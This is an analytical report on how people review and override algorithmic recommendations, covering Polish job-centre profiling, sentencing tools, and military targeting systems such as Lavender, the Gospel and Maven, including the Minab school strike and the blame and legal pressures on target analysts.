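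Some counsellors also got the result they wanted without an override. They hid the list of possible answers from the person they were interviewing, as the ministry advised, and chose whichever answer seemed closest. The list of obstacles to finding work didn't include homelessness, so one counsellor entered it as "too much competition" when she thought the only problem was the lack of an address. Others made sure that homeless people were put in the lowest profile whatever their automatic score. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska point out that the computer's records don't show most of this discretion. The override rate therefore understates the counsellors' influence, though it isn't clear that unemployed people benefited from it.

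An organisation could separate the explanations by recording what staff think before they see the recommendation, and by varying the rules between offices:

| Reason for the low rate | Opinions formed without the system | Drop the written reason but keep the log | Keep the written reason but hide names from managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff agree with the system | Rarely differ from it | No change | No change |
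| Writing a reason takes too long | Often differ | More overrides | Little change |
| Staff fear their managers | Often differ | Little change | More overrides |
| Staff have no time to think | Differ more often if staff get more time | Little change | Little change |

Agreement between people and the software still wouldn't prove that the system was good, because both can make the same mistakes. To establish that, the organisation needs to know how the cases turned out, or to have independent experts decide a sample of them again. It could also insert test cases with known errors, much as the fault in Allegheny did by accident.

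A low override rate limits how many errors staff can be catching. If a system is wrong in 10% of cases and staff override it in 0.58%, they catch at most about 6% of its errors, even if every override is correct. A high rate doesn't guarantee good judgment either, since bail judges have overridden an algorithm and done worse than it did.

Override rates are also hard to compare between offices. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) found that senior staff at Allegheny's hotline were far more likely than junior staff to recommend an investigation, even for reports with the same score and similar characteristics. An office with many senior staff could therefore override low scores more often without being under any less pressure. Some staff also override for reasons that have little to do with the individual case. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce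 Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (GroupLens, 2022) reports that workers said the tool scored families too high if they had often used public services, and that they tried to compensate.

### Judges who ignored an adopted tool

Adoption sometimes gives a system almost no authority. Early in the pandemic, Pennsylvania told its criminal courts to start consulting a tool that estimates whether an offender will be convicted again. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 judges and other court officials, and found that nearly all the judges ignored the tool, calling it "useless" and "a waste of time". Four judges were enthusiastic about risk assessment in general, but only one of them said they regularly consulted this tool, and it had never changed what they did. Early data from the state sentencing commission also showed no effect.

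Pruss doesn't attribute this to distrust of technology, since most of the judges wanted more data when sentencing. But the tool gave them little they could use. After years of public opposition, the commission had removed the risk scores from what judges saw. The tool only suggested that judges order more information about low-risk and high-risk defendants. This was usually a background report, which in many counties contained nothing a judge couldn't learn by talking to the defendant. The report could take 60 days to prepare, and a low-risk defendant might spend that time in jail.

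The judges seem to have faced no penalty for ignoring the tool, and several things probably protected them. Some didn't know what the tool did or where to find its output, which suggests that nobody was checking whether they used it. No score was displayed, so a reporter would also have found it harder to write that a judge had ignored a warning. A sentencing commission also can't dismiss a judge, and one judge told Pruss, "I was elected to be a judge, not a robot".

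But professional status can't be the whole explanation. Kentucky's bail judges had similar standing, yet they became more lenient when a law recommended leniency and required them to give a reason for disagreeing. The comparison is rough because the Kentucky recommendation came from the legislature and was much clearer about what to do.

People can avoid a system even without a judge's job security. Adensamer and colleagues cite research in courts and online newsrooms in which managers praised their new algorithms while employees avoided them where they could. They also cite work suggesting that people with little say accept a system's decisions without question. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, found that policy, the organisation, professionalism and the technology itself all shaped how Polish caseworkers oversaw the profiling algorithm. A naviHealth case manager also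 had professional training, but she worked under a numerical target and for an employer who could fire her.

### Reviewing approvals as closely as overrides

Giving staff a formal right to override doesn't remove these pressures. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) notes in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) that the European Union's AI Act treats human involvement as a protection against harm from algorithmic decisions. But Polish counsellors had the right to override, and it protected very few people.

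A more direct remedy is to review decisions that follow the system as closely as those that override it. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a year, of which 200 are overrides. If 30% of the overrides and 5% of the other decisions are wrong, there are 60 errors from overriding the system and 490 from following it. An agency that reviews only overrides will find at most the 60, and it will criticise only people who disagreed with the system.

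To remove employees' incentive to approve recommendations just to avoid review, the agency has to give every decision the same chance of review. Suppose employees override 200 recommendations and approve 9,800. If the agency reviews 100 of each, an override has a one-in-two chance of review and an approval has a one-in-98 chance, so an employee who wants to avoid attention should still approve. If the agency instead picks 5% of all decisions at random, it will review about 10 overrides and 490 approvals.

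Ten overrides are too few to show whether staff override well. The agency could study the rest with the names removed, and use the results for training and for improving the system, but not for judging individuals. Even under equal review, reviewers may judge a failed override more harshly once they find it, and this approach would help with that too. Where the file allows, the agency could also hide the system's recommendation from reviewers until they give their opinion.

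Requiring written reasons only for overrides also makes agreement easier. But where interviews last five minutes, even one minute spent typing a reason for every decision would add a fifth to the time. The software could instead require a reason in a random one in twenty cases, whether or not the person had followed the recommendation. "The system recommended it" shouldn't count as a reason, or agreeing would still be easier than overriding.

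People affected by a decision can also expose errors that a manager would miss. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital-rights group that gathered statistics from 100 job centres, recommended giving unemployed people a right to appeal against their profile. Without appeals, a counsellor who accepted a bad profile was unlikely to learn of the mistake. NaviHealth's patients had a right of appeal, so the company could have used successful appeals to identify wrongful denials.

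Equal review would do little for someone whose employer still counts every extra day against her, and armed forces that adopt software to process more targets could create the same difficulty. Equal review also assumes that staff have the time and information to disagree. Adensamer and colleagues designed a questionnaire to help organisations find people who are responsible for a system's results but have no authority to change anything. The pandemic stopped them from testing it in workplaces, and equal review seems not to have been tested either. An agency could test equal review by introducing it in half of its offices and comparing how many of the system's known errors staff catch in each half.

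## How machine-nominated targets are reviewed, and what is known about rejecting them

Military reviewers may have too little time or information to find fault with a target that software has proposed. Armed forces still assure people, much like hospitals and courts do, that a person decides whether to follow the software's recommendation.

The best-documented systems are Lavender and the Gospel, which Israel has used in Gaza, and the Maven Smart System, which American forces used heavily against Iran in 2026. Most of the public evidence about how people review these systems' output comes from anonymous soldiers and officials.

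### One nomination, from sensor to strike

Suppose software proposes an attack on a building beside a naval base. A planned American strike would go roughly like this:

1. Software combines the data. Maven merges radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield, as Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, explained in March 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The building appears on a map or a list of suggested targets.
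2. An analyst compares the suggestion with the intelligence held on the site. She can drop it, ask for more information or pass it on. Her conclusions go into the target's file, which later reviewers rely on.
3. Other intelligence staff may *vet* the target by checking that the intelligence behind it is accurate. They can dispute the evidence, but American doctrine makes this step optional, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.
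4. Military lawyers advise on whether the building is a lawful target, and planners estimate how many civilians an attack would harm. A lawyer's objection stops the strike only if the commander accepts it. A high estimate may lead planners to choose another weapon or time, or may send the decision to a more senior officer.
5. A commander decides whether to strike, and is responsible for distinguishing military from civilian objects.

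The command's staff can consult the file throughout, as can investigators if the strike goes wrong. If the analyst approves the nomination, several others may review it, and she may count on them to catch any mistake. If she rejects it, the commander may never hear of it. If she has doubts but lets it through, her doubts help only if she records them where the next reviewer will look.

A strike in the middle of a battle allows much less review, and an analyst may have only seconds to contest a detection. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 attack in Syria during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven's image-recognition software detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The strike killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The military rejected his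 claim and never released the results of a second review.

Outsiders usually can't examine the decision at all. As Shabibi notes, the number of American strikes that Maven's algorithms have assisted is classified.

### Lavender and the Gospel

According to Common Dreams, the Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender marks people. Both became widely known when the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published investigations of them, the Gospel in late 2023 and Lavender in April 2024. For the Lavender investigation, the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war in Gaza.

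The systems greatly increased the number of nominations. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that Israel had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that a machine had produced 100 a day during the war of 2021. The systems were also meant to speed up approval. A 2021 book quoted in AllSides' *‘Lavender’* (2024) described a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. +972 identified its author as the commander of the intelligence unit 8200. The book is good evidence of what a senior officer wanted before the war that began in 2023, but not of how reviewers behaved during it.

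The main evidence on how these targets are reviewed is officers' testimony. Abraham's *‘Lavender’* reports that the army relied almost completely on the system in the first weeks of the war, and that it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to an extract published by Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to check thoroughly why the machine had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One source said that reviewers often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to confirm that the person was male.

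At 20 seconds each, one analyst could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At half an hour each, the same job would take her nearly nine years. (The army may not have reviewed every name for attack, so these figures only show how much the pace matters.)

Checking the person's sex gave reviewers a reason to reject a woman whom the software had marked by mistake, but it couldn't reveal that a man was a civilian who shared a militant's name. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) recounts that +972 reported an error rate of 10%. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, and the reviewers would have missed almost all of the men among them.

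The Israeli military disputed this account. It said the computer's output was only advisory and people made the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. In a statement quoted by The Conversation, it said analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the definitions in international law and in the military's own rules.

Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the military's and the officers' accounts partly consistent, since both have a person approving what the machine proposes. They differ on what that person does. The military stated a rule requiring independent examination, whereas the officers described a practice of spending 20 seconds on it. These accounts can both be true, unless the army told officers that they could skip the check.

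### Pressure to produce targets

In the 2023 investigation of the Gospel, a source in the army's targets division told +972 and Local Call that staff prepared targets automatically from a checklist, worked quickly and had no time to examine each one in depth. The source felt that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. According to Longreads (2023), a former intelligence officer spoke of a "mass assassination factory". In a passage quoted by the campaign group BDS Movement in *Everything is intentional*, the same officer said the emphasis was on quantity, although a person did look over the targets before each attack.

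A count of this kind would discourage even correct rejections, much as naviHealth's target discouraged justified extensions. Taking longer over each file would also lower an analyst's count. But the source didn't mention a quota that staff had to reach, or describe what happened to people who produced too few targets. The remark is one anonymous person's impression of how superiors judged the work.

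The officers also complained about their workload. According to The Conversation, an Israeli intelligence source told Middle East Eye in 2023 that having a person review every AI-generated target in Gaza was "not feasible at all". This is a second outlet's report of the same general problem, but it also relies on an anonymous source.

### The Maven Smart System

Maven has much better official documentation. Shabibi, citing a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson, writes that the Pentagon's Project Maven first used its image-recognition software in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. Google, the first technology partner, left in 2018 after protests, and the software company Palantir replaced it.

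In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets of recent air strikes. Airwars, which tracks civilian casualties, calls this the first public statement of its kind about individual American strikes. The Pentagon later admitted that the strikes had caused one civilian casualty.

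By March 2026 every American regional command was using the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). On 9 March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make it a *program of record*, an established programme with its own long-term funding, by the end of the fiscal year in September. He wrote that this would provide "stable funding and resourcing", according to DefenseScoop (2026). DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes the deadline as ambitious.

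The number of Maven Smart System users doubled from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by 22 September, according to a senior Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). This gives it considerable institutional authority, and may leave an analyst who doubts its output with fewer separate tools to check it against.

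Accounts differ on whether the system nominates targets. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's AI model Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war against Iran. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude did not directly create targets, but worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. In September, Pentagon officials stressed that Maven doesn't select or remove targets by itself, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). These accounts may differ mostly in wording. If the software lists sites for people to consider attacking, it is nominating targets, even if a person must make each one an official target.

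The most specific public figures on accuracy are old. Pentagon data published in 2024 put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's fell below 30%. At the overall rates, an analyst who accepted every label would make 24 more errors per 100 objects than one who ignored the labels. The software has probably improved since then. The figures also don't measure whether a target is valid, because correctly identifying a building doesn't establish who is inside.

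### Enough reviewers for 13,000 targets?

Stanley said in September 2026 that Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war. That is about 342 a day. Harper's report of the speech gives no figure for how many nominations people rejected, so the total can't show how selective they were.

The pace alone also does not prove that reviews were careless. If one analyst spent half an hour on each target, 342 targets would take 171 hours, or a day's work for about 21 people. An organisation with 100,000 Maven users could presumably find that many, and staff could have reviewed many of the targets before the war began.

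But few of those users may be trained for this work. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs, according to The Decoder. The workload also rose suddenly in the weeks before the war, when officials added hundreds of locations to the lists of potential targets. Each location came with reams of intelligence, some of it years old. The Washington Post reported that this may have been too much for Centcom's analysts, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*.

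### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported that 157 people were killed, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

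The error had begun years earlier. The United States had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an American analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. But nobody had linked that tool to the official target database, and commanders never received the warning. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database.

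Bloomberg's investigation, as summarised by EconoTimes, reported that military records still labelled the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and that Maven recommended it for attack on the first day. People involved in the military's internal review told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff had trusted the recommendations too much. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had cut the time spent on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts and decisions about their team's role.

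Centcom reviewed targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone started the optional vetting process for this target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* instead attributed the strike to people. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence but can amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people exercise judgment. These explanations are compatible. People left a false label in the database, the software put the site on a list, and the speed of the process left less chance to find the mistake.

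The 2019 note may be the most important detail for someone trying to contest a target. An analyst questioned the official description of the site, and there is no sign that anyone pressured or punished them for it. The warning had no effect because later reviewers didn't see it. An analyst in 2026 who checked Maven's recommendation only against the database would have found that the two matched. The match would have looked like confirmation, even though both contained the same error.

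Centcom's staff were reportedly overconfident, which is also different from being afraid of blame. As reported, Minab was a case of automation bias and bad data, with no direct evidence that reviewers suspected a mistake and kept quiet.

Investigators could establish whether anyone had doubts, but their work has been slow. In July, CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that leaders had held off for months on ordering the intelligence review that normally follows such an incident. EconoTimes reported that the Pentagon had still not published its findings by 23 October.

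The Yeshiva World, citing Bloomberg, reported in September that Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to the Maven system. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. Centcom has also strengthened its procedures for rechecking planned targets before a strike.

These changes could make a rejection easier to defend, because an analyst who doubts a target could cite the system's own warning. If the system gives no warning, though, rejection could become harder, because she would seem to be disagreeing with two checks instead of one. Maven still can't correct outdated entries in the official database, so someone has to act on what it flags.

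### Did reviewers feel unable to say no?

A reviewer may approve nearly every target without feeling pressure to do so, and may feel that pressure even if no one has been punished for rejecting one. The accounts give different kinds of evidence about approval, pressure and punishment.

| System | Reviewers rarely rejected nominations | Reviewers felt unable to reject them | Someone was punished for a rejection |
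|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender | Anonymous officers: "rubber stamp" reviews of about 20 seconds (2024) | Little direct evidence; officers had permission to skip a thorough check | None described |
| The Gospel | Anonymous staff: quick work from a checklist (2023) | Anonymous staff: no time to look closely, and a sense that output counted (2023) | None described |
| Maven | Anonymous people close to the inquiry: too much confidence in its recommendations (2026) | Possible overload of analysts, from press reports (2026) | None described |

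The first claim has the most support, particularly for Lavender, but even there it rests on descriptions, because nobody has published the share of nominations that reviewers rejected. An officer who calls himself a rubber stamp presumably rejected few, but six officers' accounts can't show what happened in every unit or every month of the war.

The evidence for the second claim is mostly about how little time reviewers had. As with the Polish counsellors' five-minute interviews, the pace may have kept reviewers from forming an opinion that they could then suppress. A promise not to blame them for rejecting targets would not fix that. The source who felt judged by the number of targets comes closest to describing pressure on people who did have doubts.

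Nobody in these accounts describes punishment for rejecting a target, but that is only weak evidence that none occurred. The reporters were mainly investigating how civilians came to die, and a soldier might hesitate to discuss discipline that could identify him. Commanders can also discourage rejections without formal punishment, for example through poor evaluations or a transfer to another job.

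### What official policy promises

The best-known American policy on human control is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rules on autonomy in weapons. The January 2023 version requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define an appropriate level as a number of minutes or a set of checks.

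The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. A program that only suggests targets to an analyst is not a weapon, even though its suggestion may lead to an attack. The directive can therefore require human judgment when a weapon is used but leave the earlier review of a nominated target to other rules and each command's usual practice.

Official statements about Maven also tend to leave out how people review nominations. Pentagon officials say that human commanders decide on strikes, and the retired general David Petraeus said in October 2026 that he believed a person had made the final decision at Minab. Both statements can be true even if nobody examined the nomination properly. TechFinitive's *Is the military’s use of AI to blame for civilian casualties* quotes more useful questions from members of Congress, who asked at what point people review AI output and whether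 anyone had verified that the Minab target was accurate.

In the memo, Feinberg promises rigorous testing standards and clear lines of accountability for performance, according to Bloomberg (2026). Analysts could learn from such testing when to distrust the software. Clear accountability could help or hurt them, depending on whether the Pentagon holds them responsible for approving invalid targets, for slowing the process down, or for both.

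An analyst who thinks the evidence for a target is weak can cite the Pentagon's law of war manual. As revised in July 2023, it directs commanders to presume that a person or object is protected from attack unless the available information indicates otherwise. This presumption helps less when the available information is clear but wrong, as it was at Minab.

Military law also protects soldiers who refuse unlawful orders, but this protection is poorly suited to target review. A nomination isn't an order, and an analyst who rejects a nomination usually thinks the evidence is too weak, not that she has been told to commit a crime. If the target later proves valid, the rule on unlawful orders won't help her justify rejecting it. She would need a different rule that bars her superiors from holding a reasonable rejection against her, even if it turns out to be a mistake.

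### Testing reviewers directly

An armed force could find out before a disaster whether its analysts are afraid to reject nominations. The combat-identification experiment described earlier used students, so it is a limited guide to how analysts behave.

A better experiment would give working analysts realistic target files, some with a planted fault, such as a former military building that is now a school. The researchers would tell half the analysts that Maven had nominated the targets and the other half that a colleague had. They would also tell half of each group that a superior would see the name of anyone who rejected a target. All the analysts would have the same time and information.

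If analysts miss more faults when they think Maven nominated the target, whether or not a superior will see who rejected it, they probably trust Maven too much. If that difference appears only when a superior will see who rejected the target, fear of the consequences is the more likely reason. If analysts miss the faults in every group but find them when they have ten minutes instead of one, the command needs more analysts or fewer nominations.

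## Whether target analysts face the same asymmetry

No published experiment seems to have asked people to judge an analyst who followed or overrode a targeting system and turned out to be wrong. The case for thinking that analysts face a blame asymmetry is therefore an argument from doctors, auditors and judges. It has four steps:

1. Observers blame a failed override more than an error made by following.
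2. The people who judge analysts react in the same way.
3. Analysts expect that reaction.
4. The expectation makes them approve nominations they doubt.

The argument depends on all four. If one fails, analysts might still approve too many targets, but for some other reason, such as lack of time.

### Killing the wrong person or sparing the right one

Most of the civilian experiments support the claim that observers blame people more for an error made by overriding an algorithm than for the same error made by following it, although the survey about judges found no asymmetry. But the two radiologists, Ames and Bell, made the same error, since both missed a bleed. A target analyst's two possible errors have different outcomes, because a wrongful strike kills somebody and a missed target leaves somebody alone.

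An analyst who overrides the software by rejecting a target probably benefits from people's tendency to blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites several studies that found this tendency even when the results were equally bad. Suppose that overriding the software adds 20 points of blame and taking action adds 30. An analyst who rejects a valid target would then get 10 points less blame than one who approves an invalid target, despite the penalty for overriding.

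An override can also lead to an attack. When the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, according to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output. Critics could object to both the override and the killing. They could raise both objections against an analyst who approved a strike on a building after Maven had flagged it as apparently in civilian use.

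People don't always prefer inaction in war, however. In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz (2017) ran three surveys about a missile strike on a terrorist compound. Launching the missile would risk a child's life, and cancelling the strike would risk a terrorist attack. The decision fell to a human drone pilot, an AI agent or an autonomous drone. Many participants were unwilling to judge a machine morally, but among the rest, more than 80% said the missile should be launched, whichever of the three was deciding.

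The surveys also found that whether the missile was launched affected blame differently for the human pilot and the machines. Malle and colleagues attribute this difference to people readily thinking of a pilot as part of a chain of command, which gives the pilot a justification they don't extend to a machine. In a later review, *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, Malle and Scheutz (2021) add that people can imagine what the decision was like for a human.

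Most of these participants thought it was wrong for a pilot to cancel the strike to spare the child, so an analyst can't count on the public to favour restraint. But no decision aid had advised the pilot, so the surveys can't show a penalty for overriding one. The participants also knew that the compound held terrorists, whereas an analyst who rejects a nomination usually doubts that the target is what the software suggests.

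Two other studies suggest that a machine can protect the people who work with it. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, asked a representative sample of the US public about mistakes by drones that killed civilians. The more autonomous the machine was, the less people blamed its operator. (Kennedy and Ozer also worked on the survey about judges, in which following an algorithm gave no protection.)

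*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2023) analyses answers from 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. In the scenario, a general sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, but the pilot, either a human or an AI system, bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. Participants were quite willing to hold the AI morally responsible and partly excused the humans who interacted with it.

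In both studies the machine had control that a targeting program doesn't have. Sharing the work with an AI may have the opposite effect. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that people assigned more responsibility to a person who was paired with an AI, because they thought the AI had less autonomy. An analyst is somewhere between an operator watching an autonomous drone and a member of such a team. Whenever armed forces insist that a human makes the decision, they make it harder for the analyst to blame the program.

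### What counts as standard in targeting?

In the chemotherapy experiments, overriding the AI clearly counted against a doctor only when its advice matched standard care. Unlike medicine, with its customary doses, targeting has at least two competing ideas of what is normal.

Either the law or the unit's habits can determine which choice counts as normal for an analyst. Under the presumption of protection in the Pentagon's manual, the normal choice is to reject a poorly supported nomination. But if analysts approve 95 of every 100 nominations, a rejection is unusual regardless of the manual, and norm theory predicts more blame if it goes wrong. A military lawyer reviewing the case might start from the presumption, while a commander in a fast campaign might start from what the unit usually does.

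Software can also change how much restraint is normal. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, notes that the law permits armed forces to attack lawful targets but doesn't oblige them to. They often hold back for moral or practical reasons, or because they can't attack everything. He contrasts a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that produces 50 in a day. He worries that such systems will erode restraint even when every target is lawful.

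His argument is theoretical and doesn't concern blame, but it has a consequence for analysts. An army that can attack only a few of its targets leaves most of them alone, so nobody needs a special reason to drop one. If the same army becomes able to attack nearly all of them, dropping one requires an explanation.

Commanders may face a similar change in expectations. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) argues that a commander who knowingly chooses a less discriminating human process over a more precise but less proven AI may also be morally at fault. Superiors who accept this might regard refusing to use the software as negligent. But Filler assumes that the AI is more precise and tightly constrained, and the argument is about which process to use, so it gives an analyst no reason to accept a nomination that the evidence contradicts.

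### Superiors, investigators and courts

An analyst's superiors write her evaluations and decide where she works next. Investigators may examine her decisions after a disaster, and a court might occasionally become involved. Lay jurors rarely judge her work, but the public influences those who do through politicians and the press.

There is some reason to expect the people who judge target analysts to behave like the observers in the civilian experiments. German physicians and American judges were also harsher on professionals who departed from a decision aid, so professional knowledge doesn't seem to remove the asymmetry.

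The main objection is that superiors, unlike jurors with no stake in the case, have their own interests. A commander who has just lost soldiers may want to know who dropped the man responsible from the target list. A commander who approved a strike that killed civilians has a reason to defend the analyst who recommended it, because criticism of the analyst would also be criticism of the commander. Another may distrust the software and be glad that somebody challenged it.

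The closest evidence on what senior officers think is *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026), which reports an October 2023 survey experiment with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Kahn and colleagues say this line of research shows that military people trust AI in theory but have a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI". Officers with that outlook might respect an analyst who overrides a system for good reasons, but the experiment measured their trust in AI, not how they would judge a subordinate after a failure.

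Public reactions seem to depend on intent. Inkstick's *Deep Dive* describes a dissertation by Roblin, who ran six survey experiments on civilian deaths. Support for using force fell as the deaths went from accidental to foreseeable to intentional, and people relied more on moral than legal reasoning. A strike based on faulty software may look like an accident, which would protect an analyst who approved it in good faith from blame. If she had recorded doubts and approved it anyway, the deaths would look foreseeable. She therefore has a reason to leave out of the file doubts that the next reviewer might have seen.

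### The legal test

The law of armed conflict judges a decision to attack by what the person knew, or could reasonably have found out, at the time. In 1948, for example, an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of a charge over his devastation of northern Norway. He had devastated the region because he wrongly expected a Soviet advance, but the judges based their decision on how the situation had honestly appeared to him.

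Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires people planning an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. The Lieber Institute's *Clarity and Consequence* describes the article as requiring diligence rather than success. The United States hasn't ratified the treaty, but its own manual contains similar duties.

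How much diligence the law requires depends on the situation. A pilot in supersonic combat may have only a few seconds to check the sensors, which leaves little information reasonably available. An analyst preparing a strike for next week can look up old images or ask a colleague. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate its results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If commanders chose that pace unnecessarily, it would be a poor excuse for them, but perhaps a better one for an analyst who couldn't change it.

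An analyst who approves an invalid target can cite the machine's nomination in her defense, because it was part of the information that made the target look valid. The nomination helps her most if the system has a good record on that kind of target and she checked what she could. It helps little if she knew the system was often wrong or relied on its output instead of checking.

The system can also make an analyst's position worse. The Lieber Institute article says that newer aircraft combine data from many sensors, which reduces the uncertainty that once excused mistakes. An analyst who could have opened last month's satellite image with one click has less excuse for relying on an old one. Minab raises the harder question of whether a warning counts as reasonably available if it sits in a separate tool that nobody connected to the target database.

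An analyst who rejects a valid target doesn't breach the law on precautions, because that law doesn't require her to attack. Her superiors can discipline her for careless work, but she hasn't endangered any civilian by attacking. Only an analyst who approves a target risks being linked to a war crime, and even then a prosecutor would normally have to prove more than an honest mistake. The legal risk therefore favours rejecting. This differs from medicine, where a patient can sue over either mistake.

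### Which errors come to light

Armed forces discover only some of their errors.

A wrongful strike is more likely to be discovered if the victims have influential people to speak for them. According to Shabibi, an American strike in Somalia in September 2016 killed up to 22 allied fighters. An allied force can count its own dead and complain to the Americans directly. The farm worker who survived the Maven-assisted attack in Syria had no such backing, and the military rejected his account.

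Outsiders often identify the victims. Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, died in a US strike in Iraq in 2024. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* credits The Independent and Airwars with identifying him as the first publicly known victim of an air strike in which officials had acknowledged AI-assisted targeting.

The armed forces may also count a wrongful strike as a success. On 29 August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. American officials first said it had stopped an imminent attack on the airport, and admitted the mistake almost three weeks later, after journalists had investigated. *Above the law* (2023) uses this strike to introduce the biases that affect people who interpret drone images. If a misread image leads to a strike, someone who uses similar images to check the result may misread those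 too.

Even when the military admits a mistake, it doesn't necessarily blame the people who made it. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, notes that the United States called the Kabul strike a "tragic mistake". It called its 2015 attack on an Afghan medical facility, which killed at least 42 people, a "tragic incident". The military disciplined 16 people over the 2015 attack, none of whom faced criminal charges, and disciplined nobody over the Kabul strike. Talbert and Wolfendale argue that American military and political leaders have failed to take moral responsibility for unjustified killings of civilians.

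Missed targets usually leave even less evidence. A militant whom an analyst rejects as a target may leave the area, die in another attack or never do anything that anyone connects with him. But software makes some of these errors easier to trace. A militant whom no analyst noticed used to leave no record of a missed opportunity, but the system may now hold a dated nomination with the name of the person who rejected it, much as a radiology program keeps the flag that a doctor dismissed.

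Which error is more likely to surface depends on where and how the war is fought:

| Circumstances | Error more likely to surface | Decision this favours |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters and aid groups can reach the site | Wrongful strike | Rejecting |
| The military checks the damage only from the air | Missed target, if either | Approving |
| The enemy can soon attack nearby troops | Missed target | Approving |
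| The enemy is far away and rarely strikes back | Wrongful strike | Rejecting |

These circumstances can have opposite effects. In a besieged city, the enemy may be close to the troops while residents film the ruined houses.

### A rejected commander

Suppose software nominates a man as a target, identifying him as the commander of a rocket unit mainly because of his phone contacts. An analyst, Dunn, finds that several relatives share the phone and that the only photograph is five years old. She rejects the nomination and records her reasons. Three weeks later, the man leads an attack that kills four soldiers on her side.

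The soldiers' unit learns of the attack immediately, but not of Dunn's decision. Someone has to work out who led the attack, search for earlier intelligence on him, and find the nomination. Any step could fail, but officers have strong reasons to pursue them after losing four soldiers, and the search itself may take seconds.

The file would then show a correct nomination and only Dunn's name on the rejection. A rejected nomination goes no further, so no lawyer or commander would share responsibility for the decision. A reader who knows about the attack will probably find the phone contacts more convincing than Dunn did. Her written reasons are her best protection, because they show what she knew and how the evidence looked before anyone died.

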